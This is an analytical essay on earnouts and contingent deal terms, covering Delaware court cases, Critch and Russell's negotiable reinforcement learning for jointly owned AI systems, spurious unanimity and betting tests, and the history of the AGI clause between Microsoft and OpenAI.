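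| Sales of $1bn in a year | $80m | 5.1% | $4.1m | $1.1m |
| Total | $670m | | $219.7m | $180.9m |

The assumption of independence looks doubtful, because a drug that works for one autoimmune disease is more likely to work for another, but it hardly affects the total. If the drug were more likely to succeed in both diseases or fail in both, the chance of at least one success would fall by exactly as much as the chance of two successes rose. The payments for the first and second disease are the same size, so these changes cancel out before discounting. Only the sales milestone, which needed both approvals, would have been worth noticeably more.

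The choice of forecast matters far more. Estimates that Syntimmune's largest shareholder made soon after the sale would have put expected payments at about $366 million instead of $220 million. Alexion's estimates, which it cut sharply after seeing the 2021 results, would have put them much lower. Zurn rejected the shareholder's estimates because Alexion had since switched to other diseases, and rejected Alexion's reduced estimates because the company already wanted to end the programme. She also noticed mathematical errors in the work of the sellers' expert, who had treated a second success as no less likely than a first.

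If the buyer ends the project, the result that was supposed to settle the disagreement never arrives, and a judge has to choose a probability after all. In the Auris case, Will could combine estimates that both sides had made at the time of the sale. Zurn had to rely on the internal figures of the company that had broken the contract. (She remarked in a footnote that she had probably spent more time on the calculation than a court should.)

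Alexion argued that the sellers should receive nothing for any milestone that was less than 50% likely. Zurn rejected this because the sellers had lost the chance of a payment, which has value even if the payment is unlikely. The sellers asked for full payment for every milestone, which would have come to about $755 million with interest. Zurn refused that too, because it would have left the sellers much better off than if Alexion had kept its promise.

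This method compensates sellers fairly on average but does not always discourage obstruction. Suppose a court would estimate a 50% chance of reaching a milestone that triggers a $100 million payment, while the buyer has privately learned that success is almost certain. If the buyer delays the product until just after the deadline, it keeps the product and risks about $50 million in damages instead of paying $100 million.

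### What the sellers owed in return

Syntimmune had promised that the drug supplies it sold to Alexion met certain manufacturing standards. In May the court found that Syntimmune had broken that promise, and in July it confirmed that Alexion was entitled to $11,996,157 (Zurn, 2026).

The two sides then disagreed about interest on the $130 million that Alexion had owed since October 2022. Alexion wanted to subtract its own claim before calculating the interest, and the sellers wanted it subtracted afterwards. In August Zurn chose a compromise, giving the sellers interest on the full $130 million until September 2024, and after that on the $130 million minus the part of Alexion's claim that a reserve fund could not cover.

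The fund had held about $8.4 million since 2020, so most of the money for Alexion's claim was already set aside. The sellers had no such fund for the earnout and had to sue for all of it. After subtracting its claim, Alexion owes them about $299 million before interest, roughly 37% of the $800 million it had promised.

### What accountants and arbitrators decide

Companies can keep some disputes out of court by naming an accountant or an arbitrator in the contract. For example, the former owners of the software company that missed its profit target could ask an accountant whether the buyer had calculated the charge from headquarters correctly. They would normally need an arbitrator to decide whether the buyer had closed a sales office to hold profit down.

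An accountant would have been little use in the Auris case because there was no figure to recalculate. Alexion's first milestone looks better suited to an expert, since the contract listed five criteria for a successful trial and the parties disputed only two. A panel of clinical researchers might have settled it within weeks. Instead, Zurn held a seven-day trial with more than 3,400 exhibits, covering both this milestone and the claim about efforts, and began her account of the facts by explaining how antibodies work. However, the parties also disagreed about what the criteria meant, and scientists have no special skill in interpreting contracts.

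Arbitration is usually private and often faster than a lawsuit, but its mistakes are harder to correct. American courts will overturn an arbitrator's award for reasons such as bias or exceeding the powers the contract gave, but usually not for a legal mistake. J&J saved $300 million because it could appeal against Will's use of the implied covenant. If an arbitrator had made the same decision, J&J would probably have had to pay.

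### Do earnouts only postpone the argument?

Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, another Delaware judge, wrote in *Airborne Health v. Squid Soap* (2009) that an earnout often turns a disagreement about price into a later lawsuit about the outcome. The Auris and Alexion cases fit that description, since the companies could not agree on the chances of success before the sale and their lawyers were still arguing about them years later.

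But judges see only the earnouts that end up in dispute. Most of the completed earnouts in SRS Acquiom's sample ended without even a written objection from the sellers, so Laster's remark is too pessimistic as a prediction about a typical earnout.

Still, a lawsuit on the scale of Auris could cost more than a typical earnout is worth, so the sellers of a small company may have no practical way to enforce even a well-drafted efforts clause. The big judgments may help them a little by giving buyers a reason to make the promised effort or to settle.

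Comparisons between countries support the view that courts matter even when nobody sues. Viarengo found that earnouts are more common and larger where courts enforce contracts better, and reported this again in a 2018 article with Gatti and Prencipe. However, countries with good courts also tend to have reliable auditors and experienced deal lawyers, who make earnouts easier to write and check, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the courts.

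## Should a jointly owned AI system favour the owner whose predictions come true?

Johnson & Johnson and Alexion could both change course after signing their contracts, and a judge had to decide years later what they should have done. The owners of an AI system could try to avoid this by building their agreement into the system, as a rule for how it should act as evidence arrives. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) works out what such a rule must look like if the owners hold different beliefs and want the best terms available to both. Critch and Russell published a refined version the same year. Under such a rule, the system gives more and more weight to the aims of the owner who forecasts better, an effect called priority shifting.

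Two countries that cannot agree on how a shared AI system should behave may each build their own and race to finish, which leaves less time to make either system safe. Critch did this work hoping that more attractive terms for sharing would make such a race less likely.

### Fixed weights for owners who agree about the facts

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi solved a simpler version of the problem, in which people agree on how likely each outcome is. He assumed that each person maximises expected utility, as does a planner who respects every preference they all share. He proved that the planner must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes the theorem as the seminal work on combining preferences under risk. Under the theorem, the owners of a machine have only the size of each weight to negotiate.

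Alice and Bob's cake-dividing robot shows how fixed weights work. Each owner scores a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. If the robot weights them equally, giving either one the whole cake scores 0.5 × 30, or 15, while splitting it scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20, or 20, so the robot splits the cake. It would give Alice the whole cake only if 30 times her weight were more than 20, which requires a weight above two thirds. Nothing the robot sees changes the weights, so the colour of the cake makes no difference.

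### A bet on the colour of the cake

Now suppose Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. But they can agree in advance that the robot will give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, which is better than the 20 they would get from an even split:

| Robot's rule | Alice expects | Bob expects |
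|---|---|---|
| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Always give it to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| Always give it to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Give it to Alice if red, to Bob if green | 27 | 27 |

No fixed weights can give both owners 27. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. If her weight is higher, she always gets everything, and if it is lower, Bob does. At exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but one owner would still expect no more than 20.

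The bet is attractive only because Alice and Bob disagree so much. If each were 60% sure of their colour, they would each expect 18 from the bet, less than the 20 they would get from splitting the cake. Half a cake is worth two thirds as much to them as a whole one, so each must be more than two thirds confident to prefer the bet.

### Why the weights have to move

Critch and Russell's proof covers any number of decisions and observations. Each rule the robot could follow has a utility that Alice expects by her own beliefs and a utility that Bob expects by his. Each rule is therefore a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical. The robot can also choose between two rules at random before it starts, which gives any point on the straight line between those rules' points. The points therefore form a convex shape.

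A Pareto-optimal policy is a point on the upper right edge of this shape, where no other policy helps one owner without harming the other. Because the edge has no dents, a straight line can rest against it at any such point, and the slope of the line gives a pair of weights. For some weights w(A) and w(B) that add up to 1, the policy therefore maximises:

w(A) × Alice's expected utility by Alice's beliefs + w(B) × Bob's expected utility by Bob's beliefs

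This resembles Harsanyi's sum, but Alice's half uses her probabilities and Bob's half uses his. It equals the expected score of an imaginary robot that is unsure which of two worlds it is in. With probability w(A), the world works as Alice believes and the robot's job is to please her. With probability w(B), the world works as Bob believes and its job is to please him. The best policy for the imaginary robot is therefore also the best policy for the real one.

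The imaginary robot can learn from what it sees. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, it multiplies the probability of each world by the chance of its observations in that world. The real robot must treat the owners' weights in the same way. At each step, it chooses the action that maximises:

w(A) × P(A) × Alice's expected utility + w(B) × P(B) × Bob's expected utility

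Here P(A) is the probability, under Alice's beliefs, of the robot's observations so far given its actions, and P(B) is the same probability under Bob's beliefs. Each expected utility now takes those observations into account. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, P(A) always equals P(B), so the ratio of the weights never changes and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. Alice now has 90% of the total weight, more than the two thirds she needs to get the whole cake, so the robot gives it to her.

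The weights can also shift gradually. Suppose the robot runs a shop, and Alice wants to spend any spare cash on higher wages while Bob wants to take it as profit. Alice thinks sales have an 80% chance of rising in any month, and Bob thinks they have a 40% chance. If they start with equal weights and sales rise two months in a row, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.32, and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.08. The robot now counts Alice's wish for higher wages four times as heavily as Bob's wish for profit, although the sales figures are not evidence of which use of the money is better.

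If sales then fall, which Alice thought 20% likely and Bob 60%, the ratio drops to 4 to 3. If sales instead rise in each of the first ten months, the ratio passes 1,000 to 1. The weights hardly change when both owners gave the outcome nearly the same probability, as happens in most months if they disagree only about a rare disaster.

Even after Alice's beliefs have predicted better, the robot still uses Bob's to work out what would be good for him, but it gives the answer less weight. It never settles on a single forecast of its own. Critch admits that the imaginary robot is unnatural, because it treats a question of fact and a question of value as one question. It assumes that either Alice is right about both how the world works and what to aim for, or Bob is right about both.

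### The frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent that follows the rule. It moved around a grid representing a frozen lake with two possible goals, one for each owner. The confident owner believed every move would succeed, while the cautious owner believed each move had a 20% chance of failing and making the agent slip to a neighbouring square.

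On a lake where the agent never slipped, it first headed for the cautious owner's goal, then turned towards the confident owner's goal after eight successful moves. The confident owner had been certain that each move would succeed, while the cautious owner had thought it 80% likely. Eight successes in a row therefore multiplied the confident owner's weight relative to the cautious owner's by 1 ÷ 0.8⁸, or about 6.

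On a slippery lake, the agent's first move failed. The confident owner had thought this impossible, so that owner's weight fell to zero and the agent went to the cautious owner's goal. No later success could have restored the weight, because zero multiplied by any number is zero. Any owner who rules out something that then happens permanently loses all influence in the same way.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing owner would have rated its prospects along the way. The cautious owner expected to do well until the agent turned, and then its expectations fell sharply. The confident owner lost hope at the first slip. Desai and colleagues recognise that owners in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. Their simulated owners could not, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but is not evidence that real partners would accept the result.

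### What the theorem assumes about the owners

Pareto optimality does not determine the starting weights. Critch points out that a robot that served Alice alone would be Pareto-optimal, because any change that helped Bob would harm her. The owners have to bargain over the weights, and each will compare the offer with what it could get by building its own system. A company with plenty of computing power and a nearly finished rival model could therefore demand a large weight before anyone has predicted anything.

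Companies often don't meet the theorem's condition that the owners know each other's beliefs and have finished revising their own. For example, if Auris had known that Johnson & Johnson was holding back news about its lung study, it should have treated Johnson & Johnson's forecasts as evidence and revised its own. Critch suggests that an owner might give up some of its weight in exchange for the other's information, but leaves the procedure to future work.

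The owners may not state their beliefs honestly. In a review published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer of Desai and colleagues' paper thought that the rule removes the problem of cheating, since it rewards owners whose stated beliefs predict well. Critch was less optimistic, and the cake example supports him. Suppose Alice and Bob have already agreed on equal starting weights. Alice is still 90% sure of red but says that the two colours are equally likely, while Bob honestly says that green is 90% likely.

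If the cake is red, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.1 and Alice gets all of it. If the cake is green, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.9, which leaves Alice with just over a third of the weight, so the robot splits the cake. By her real beliefs, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20, or 29, instead of the 27 she would expect if she were honest, because she still gets all of a red cake and also gets part of a green one. Bob expects only 18, which is less than he would get from an even split. He might therefore insist on a larger starting weight, but he would be bargaining on the basis of beliefs that Alice does not hold.

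The rule also assumes that the owners cannot influence what the system observes. The formula accounts for the robot's actions but not for theirs. If Bob bakes the cake, he can make it green. Krafton had similar power over its studio's revenue when it kept a game off the market. Owners could be even more tempted to manipulate what an AI system observes under this rule, because a manipulated observation would affect the weights in every later decision, whereas an earnout usually has a maximum and an end date.

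The theorem also doesn't cover what owners do after they switch the system on. Critch and Russell leave for future work the case in which owners keep some control. Companies that share an AI system would probably keep supplying it with computing power, data and engineers. An owner whose weight had shrunk to 5% could threaten to withdraw these unless its partner gave it back some influence. The system's behaviour would then depend both on which owner had predicted better and on which could do more damage by withdrawing.

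Finally, the policy has to remain binding. When Bob sees a red cake, he learns that he will get nothing and would be better off forcing an even split. Critch and Russell say that the benefit depends on the owners being willing to uphold the contract after its bets are settled. Companies frequently renegotiate contracts that turn out badly for one side. If Alice expects Bob to renegotiate, she should count on less than 27 from the start.

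Software might hold the owners to their agreement more firmly than a court could. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes commitments that AI agents cannot break, but warns that an enforceable agreement may not be the one the parties intended. For example, a travel contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match. The paper suggests using AI agents to search for such unintended outcomes before anyone signs. That might catch a badly worded rule about the cake, but it would not help an owner who understood the rule and later regretted it.

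### Agreement for opposite reasons

Even if all these assumptions hold, Alice and Bob's agreement has an odd basis. They want the bet because they disagree both about the colour of the cake and about who should have it. Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997.

Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country think that the bridge will bring in foreign goods and customs that sweep away the old way of life, and they look forward to it. The rest think that the neighbour's businesses will not bother with such a small country, so the bridge will add a little convenience and leave the old way of life alone, which is what they want. Everyone wants the bridge. Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat this as a reason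 to pay for it, because the two groups' reasons contradict each other. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the organisation would have to decide which group was right. (An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives a starker example, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.)

Two owners of an AI model could agree to release it for conflicting reasons. One might expect the model to replace many office workers and welcome that, while the other opposes job losses but thinks the model is too weak to cause them. A regulator could not conclude from their agreement that the release was safe or desirable.

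Disputes about AI leave plenty of room for this because they often stem from different beliefs. *Why They Disagree* (2025) examined 7,477 pairs of conflicting opinions about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. About two thirds of the disagreements were over causal claims (40.1%) or forecasts (25.7%).

Mongin considered a narrower principle, under which a planner respects a shared preference only if people also agree about the facts and about what they want. He found that even this principle can fail when people have private information. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately, and put it back. Both draw white. Each is 90% sure that the other drew black, and so 90% sure that exactly one ball was white. But an observer who hears both estimates can work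 out that both balls were white, because someone who had drawn black would have given a different estimate. A machine that averaged their estimates would be 90% sure of something false. The same could happen to a system whose owners reported their forecasts but kept their test results secret.

### A test for bets

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a test to separate bets from other agreements. Everyone involved must prefer the deal given their own beliefs, and there must also be a single belief, which nobody has to hold, that would make all of them prefer it.

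One of their examples is a computer scientist who thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success. It will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She does not want to risk her own money, so an investor puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit. He thinks the chance of success is only 30%, but still expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1, or $0.8 million. The deal passes because both would still want it if they agreed that the chance was 90%, so it does not depend on their disagreement.

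The cake bet fails because no single probability of red would make both Alice and Bob prefer it to an even split. Alice prefers it only if red is more than two thirds likely, and Bob only if red is less than one third likely.

The test is easy to pass if a deal also creates value. Take the company whose drug is awaiting approval, where the seller puts the chance of approval at 80% and the buyer at 30%. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, suggest a stricter standard, under which everyone must prefer the deal by each party's beliefs. The two tests give different answers for one version of the sale:

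| Deal | Does some shared belief support it? | Do both parties' beliefs support it? |
|---|---|---|
| $100m at closing, $300m on approval | Yes, any chance between 0% and 100% | Yes |
| Nothing at closing, $450m on approval | Yes, any chance above 50% | No |
| A $100m side bet on approval, with no sale | No | No |
| The cake bet | No | No |

The sale in which the buyer pays nothing at closing fails the stricter test because, at the buyer's estimate of 30%, the seller would expect $135 million for a company worth $155 million to it. The sale, including the gamble it contains, passes the test of Gilboa and colleagues.

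The looser test also depends on which outcomes the parties include. Gilboa and colleagues describe two people, Abigail and Bart, who each have 2 units of income to put into a joint project. Abigail is certain the project will pay her 3 and Bart nothing. Bart is certain it will pay him 3 and Abigail nothing. In a third case, which both rule out, it pays them 4 each. If all three cases were equally likely, each would expect about 2.33, more than the 2 they put in, so the project passes the test because of an outcome neither believes in. Partners in an AI system could probably always describe a future in which the system makes them both rich, so someone else would have to check the list of outcomes.

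### Owners who are unsure of their own beliefs

Few companies could honestly state a single probability that a model will be profitable or dangerous. Recent work in economics considers people who have a range of plausible probabilities instead. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) shows that spurious agreement can arise even when two people have the same range.

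In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, are considering a reform. In one state of the world, it would give Ann a utility of 30 and Bob −70, and in the other the figures are reversed. The present policy gives each of them 0. Both think the chance of the state that favours Ann is somewhere between 20% and 80%. At 80%, Ann would expect 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 from the reform, so she cannot conclude that the present policy is at least as good. At 20%, Bob would expect 10, so he cannot conclude this either. If society respects their shared doubt, it cannot conclude this either, even though the reform would lower their average utility by 20 in both states.

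Mongin showed that when people have different beliefs, a planner with its own consistent beliefs and aims can respect all their shared preferences only by adopting one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Under a stronger version of the requirement, it cannot do so at all. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the problem to people with imprecise beliefs. If these people have no most plausible estimate in common, the planner may have to follow one person's preferences entirely, even if their views are very similar.

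This result does not apply to Critch and Russell's robot, because the robot ties Alice's aims to Alice's beliefs and Bob's aims to Bob's, instead of having one set of beliefs and a separate set of aims. It can therefore act on every preference they share, including their preference for the bet. The drawback is that a good forecast about one subject gives an owner more influence over everything else.

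### Should the owners be free to bet?

The usual reply to the charge of spurious unanimity is that people are entitled to act on their own beliefs. Alice and Bob both understand the bet and want it. If someone stops them, each loses 7 units of expected utility, by their own estimates. Gilboa and colleagues reject the view that people have the same authority over their beliefs as over their tastes, but they acknowledge that others hold it. They think the case for restricting bets is strongest when an institution manages other people's money. AI developers are in a similar position, since they act for shareholders and their decisions affect many people who have no say in them.

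One NeurIPS reviewer also expected people to prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto-optimal one that might leave them with nothing. That preference is easy to defend in the cake example, where an even split gives Alice and Bob a combined utility of 40 and the bet gives them 30 whatever the colour. If utilities can be added, the bet is certain to make the pair worse off, and each accepts it only because they expect the other to bear the loss.

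Critch's practical argument is harder to dismiss. If the owners cannot agree on a policy, they may build separate systems and compete, which might be much worse for everyone, including outsiders, than sharing a system whose priorities shift. But this supports shifting the priorities only if the owners would otherwise refuse to share. Two countries that both fear a race already have a reason to share a system, whatever each thinks of the other's forecasts, and an agreement based on that reason would pass the test for bets.

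Owners can also use evidence about who predicts better without giving the better forecaster more of what it wants. If Alice keeps getting the colours right, the robot could rely on her colour predictions and still split the cake. In the shop, the AI system could order stock according to Alice's sales forecasts and still divide the spare cash equally between wages and profit. Alice and Bob would each give up a bet they expect to win, but Bob would have less to gain from tampering with the sales figures and less reason to leave after a few bad predictions.

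## What happened to the AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI?

In 2019 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in a contract that if OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), Microsoft would lose access to that technology. They changed the terms in 2023 and 2025 and appear to have dropped them in April 2026, without OpenAI ever declaring that it had reached AGI.

The AGI clause is probably the closest real example of a contingent term between organisations that disagree about what AI can do. Critch and Russell's robot would have applied a fixed rule as evidence came in, but the clause left OpenAI's directors to decide whether AGI had been reached, and OpenAI stood to gain if they decided it had.

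### The 2019 contract

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, with an option to invest a second billion. In return, according to GeekWire's account of court filings, it received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and became the company's exclusive supplier of cloud computing. OpenAI announced at the time that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison treats that phrase as the first public trace of the AGI clause.

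The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it runs to 36 pages and defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The wording comes almost unchanged from OpenAI's 2018 charter.

OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (Jin, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the board only had to make this declaration in good faith. Fortune (2024) quotes OpenAI's statement that such a system would be "excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Microsoft would presumably have kept its rights to earlier models.

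Accounts differ on how Microsoft's executives viewed the clause in 2019. Jin reports that some thought it arbitrary and unenforceable, but that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, accepted it because Microsoft was so far behind in AI. The technology news site The Information reports that the executives had few reservations, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. The two accounts may describe different executives.

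If most of them did think AGI was a fantasy, the clause made sense for the same reason many earnouts do. Suppose losing access would cost Microsoft $50 billion and gain OpenAI the same amount. If Microsoft put the chance of AGI during the contract at 1%, the clause would cost it $500 million on average. If OpenAI put the chance at 20%, the clause would be worth $10 billion to OpenAI, which could make concessions elsewhere to get it. But if Microsoft later came to agree that the chance was 20%, its expected loss would rise to $10 billion, and it would have received nothing more in return.

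### A test based on profits

When Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a second threshold, "sufficient AGI". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits investors were entitled to. The AI did not need to have earned those profits already, but Microsoft had to approve the method for deciding whether it could.

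Microsoft's share of those profits was $92 billion. California Insider reports from the Musk trial that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave this figure as the target return on its $13 billion investment. The target would rise with inflation, plus 20% a year from 2025, until OpenAI met it. Four annual increases of 20% would raise it to about $191 billion before inflation. When Musk's lawyer said the return was "not bad", Nadella replied that it could equally have been zero or negative.

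In December 2024 The Information described the profit test, a total of about $100 billion for the earliest investors, as the definition of AGI. The accounts from June 2025 describe two separate thresholds. According to Jin, OpenAI's board could still declare ordinary AGI in good faith and limit Microsoft's access to future technology. Sufficient AGI needed Microsoft's agreement and would let OpenAI sell all its technology through other cloud companies. The later version is more convincing because it explains why Microsoft was still worried about a declaration in 2025. If every declaration had required meeting the profit test, Microsoft could have relied on its power over the method.

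The $100 billion profit figure depended on a forecast, although it looks much more precise than "most economically valuable work". Accountants can check what Barber Nichols earned in 2024, but to decide whether an AI system is capable of earning $100 billion, they would have to assume what customers will pay, how much computing will cost and how soon competitors will catch up. A system expected to earn $10 billion a year would reach the total in ten years, but if competition halved its prices, it might never make a profit.

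### The dispute in 2025

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as its shareholders. It needed Microsoft's approval because, under the 2019 terms, investors who had contributed most of the money had to agree to any major change, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it.

OpenAI also faced a deadline, because a financing round led by the Japanese investment company SoftBank depended on it completing the conversion by the end of the year. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* puts OpenAI's potential loss at up to $10 billion.

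Microsoft withheld its approval of the conversion to press OpenAI either to remove the clause or to guarantee Microsoft exclusive access after AGI. OpenAI refused to remove it, according to Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025). The two sides discussed replacing AGI with "artificial superintelligence", which would have kept a trigger but put it further in the future.

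OpenAI also had a threat. Its executives discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that could outperform an advanced human programmer. Altman said AGI was close. Nadella called a company's own claim to have reached it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and suggested the real test would be the world economy growing 10% a year.

A declaration by OpenAI's board would trigger the clause, whether or not the company had built AGI. This helps explain why Microsoft fought so hard over the clause even though its chief executive, Nadella, thought AGI was remote. If the trigger had been AGI itself, a sceptic should have been happy to keep the clause and ask for something valuable in exchange. But Nadella could have thought that there was a 5% chance of real AGI by 2030 and a 50% chance that OpenAI would announce it. Microsoft could have sued, but a lawsuit might have taken years, and its products,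 such as the Copilot assistant, relied on OpenAI's models. The contract also barred Microsoft from developing AGI itself until 2030.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the disagreement was sincere, because each chief executive's view of AGI suited his company. The valuations also suited each side. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. Microsoft was exchanging a capped claim on profits for shares, so a lower valuation of OpenAI would give it a larger stake. For example, a claim worth $50 billion would be a third of a $150 billion company but a seventh of a $350 billion one.

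### The expert panel

The companies announced a compromise on October 28, 2025. Microsoft approved the conversion and received 32.5% of the new company, a stake that fell to about 27% after OpenAI issued shares to newer investors. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's future computing contracts.

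OpenAI (2025) also announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and now cover models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could also pursue AGI on its own or with other partners.

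Microsoft had reportedly feared a premature declaration of AGI (Fortune, 2025). The panel addressed that fear, but OpenAI kept the power to start the process. GeekWire describes the panel as making the declaration itself, but in the companies' own wording, OpenAI declares AGI and the panel then verifies it. Under the companies' wording, the panel could reject a false claim but could do nothing if OpenAI reached AGI and chose not to declare it.

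OpenAI still had a reason to claim it had reached AGI. Verification would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and the 20% revenue share that OpenAI paid it. OpenAI's revenue was a little over $20 billion in 2025, so if the share applied to all of it, verification would have saved OpenAI about $4 billion a year.

The companies did not announce who would choose the panel, who would sit on it or what evidence it would need. The panel's job would have been harder than recalculating an earnout, as an accountant does, because the experts would have had to interpret the definition of AGI before applying it.

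### How the clause ended

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, whose cloud business, AWS, is the main rival of Microsoft's Azure. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion and that AWS would become the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. In a joint statement with Microsoft the same day, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had reached it remained the same.

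Two months later the companies changed the contract again, apparently prompted by the Amazon deal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft was concerned that selling OpenAI's products through AWS could break the Azure agreement, and Altman and Nadella negotiated the new terms personally.

OpenAI (2026) published those terms on April 27. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company. Microsoft stops sharing its revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

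| | Early 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on AGI | OpenAI's board, in good faith | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | No role announced |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2030, excluding AGI | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until 2030 or AGI | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Through 2030 | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

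The companies did not mention AGI in the April announcement. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), Willison and Foley all infer from the phrase about technology progress that the clause is gone. That inference is safe for the payments and reasonable for the licence, which now has only an end date. But the announcement covers models and products without mentioning research methods, so it is unclear whether Microsoft's access to those methods can still end early.

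The new payment terms still depend on results, because the cap can end the payments before 2030. The companies have not published the cap, but if it were $40 billion, OpenAI would reach it after $200 billion of revenue at a 20% share. Rapid success would therefore end the payments early, as AGI would have done under the old terms, but the companies would only have to add up the payments to know when that happened.

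### How much did it resemble an earnout?

The clause's trigger is vague, which is a familiar problem in company sales. Suppose AI systems outperform people in occupations that account for 55% of all wages but only 35% of all jobs. They would then do most economically valuable work better than people if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by jobs. The definition also leaves open whether physical work counts, and whether an AI has to beat the average worker or the best one. Astellas has so far avoided $115 million in milestone payments because of a much smaller ambiguity about whether a trial could include several diseases.

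The decision also lay with a party that would gain from it. In most earnout disputes, the buyer controls the business and saves money if it misses its targets, as was true of Krafton and Johnson & Johnson. OpenAI instead stood to gain if its technology met the target, so it was more like the managers of Unknown Worlds, who had a reason to release their game early. But OpenAI was not entirely free to declare that it had reached AGI, because a judge might have asked whether its directors honestly believed it, as Delaware's courts did with the underwriter who could cancel a sale in its "absolute judgment". A declaration based on a coding agent alone would have been hard to defend, since most economically valuable work is not programming.

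The original clause was close to all-or-nothing. Microsoft might have kept its rights to one model and lost all rights to a similar one released a few months later. In October 2025 the companies extended Microsoft's license to the later models too. Exclusivity and the revenue share would still have ended all at once, but Microsoft would have lost money and an advantage over competitors instead of the technology its products needed.

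The clause mattered most as a bargaining tool, years before anyone could have shown that the trigger had been met. Krafton's lockout had a similar effect when it pushed the studio's manager into talks about a smaller earnout. But after a normal company sale, the buyer has little need for the seller's consent. Microsoft still needed OpenAI's models, and OpenAI still needed Microsoft's computing power and approval of its new structure, so either could penalize the other for refusing to agree. Their mutual dependence also gave them good reason to settle. Because they negotiated shares, cloud contracts and the clause together, outsiders can't tell what OpenAI received for giving up its sole power to declare AGI.

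The clause also didn't settle the disagreement about AGI. Gilson's buyer and seller would have learned within a year whose sales forecast was better, but in almost seven years Microsoft and OpenAI never used the agreed test to compare their different views of AGI.

### Conditions in other AI deals

Investors in AI companies also use triggers that are much easier to check, such as the condition on the SoftBank financing that OpenAI complete its conversion. Lawyers could establish in a day whether it had done so, and nobody had to agree on what AI could do. But even a clear trigger can give leverage to an outsider who can block it. Microsoft was not the investor imposing this condition, but the conversion needed its consent.

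An earlier condition was informal. In 2022 OpenAI's staff were working towards $100 million in revenue. According to GeekWire's account of the court documents, Altman had told them that Nadella and Microsoft's technology chief considered this necessary to justify the next investment, of up to $10 billion. Revenue was easy to measure, but Microsoft could still decline to invest if OpenAI reached the target, or invest if it didn't, so the target worked more like a warning than a contractual trigger. It also pushed a research laboratory to put more of its effort into selling, and OpenAI enlarged its sales and marketing team in response.

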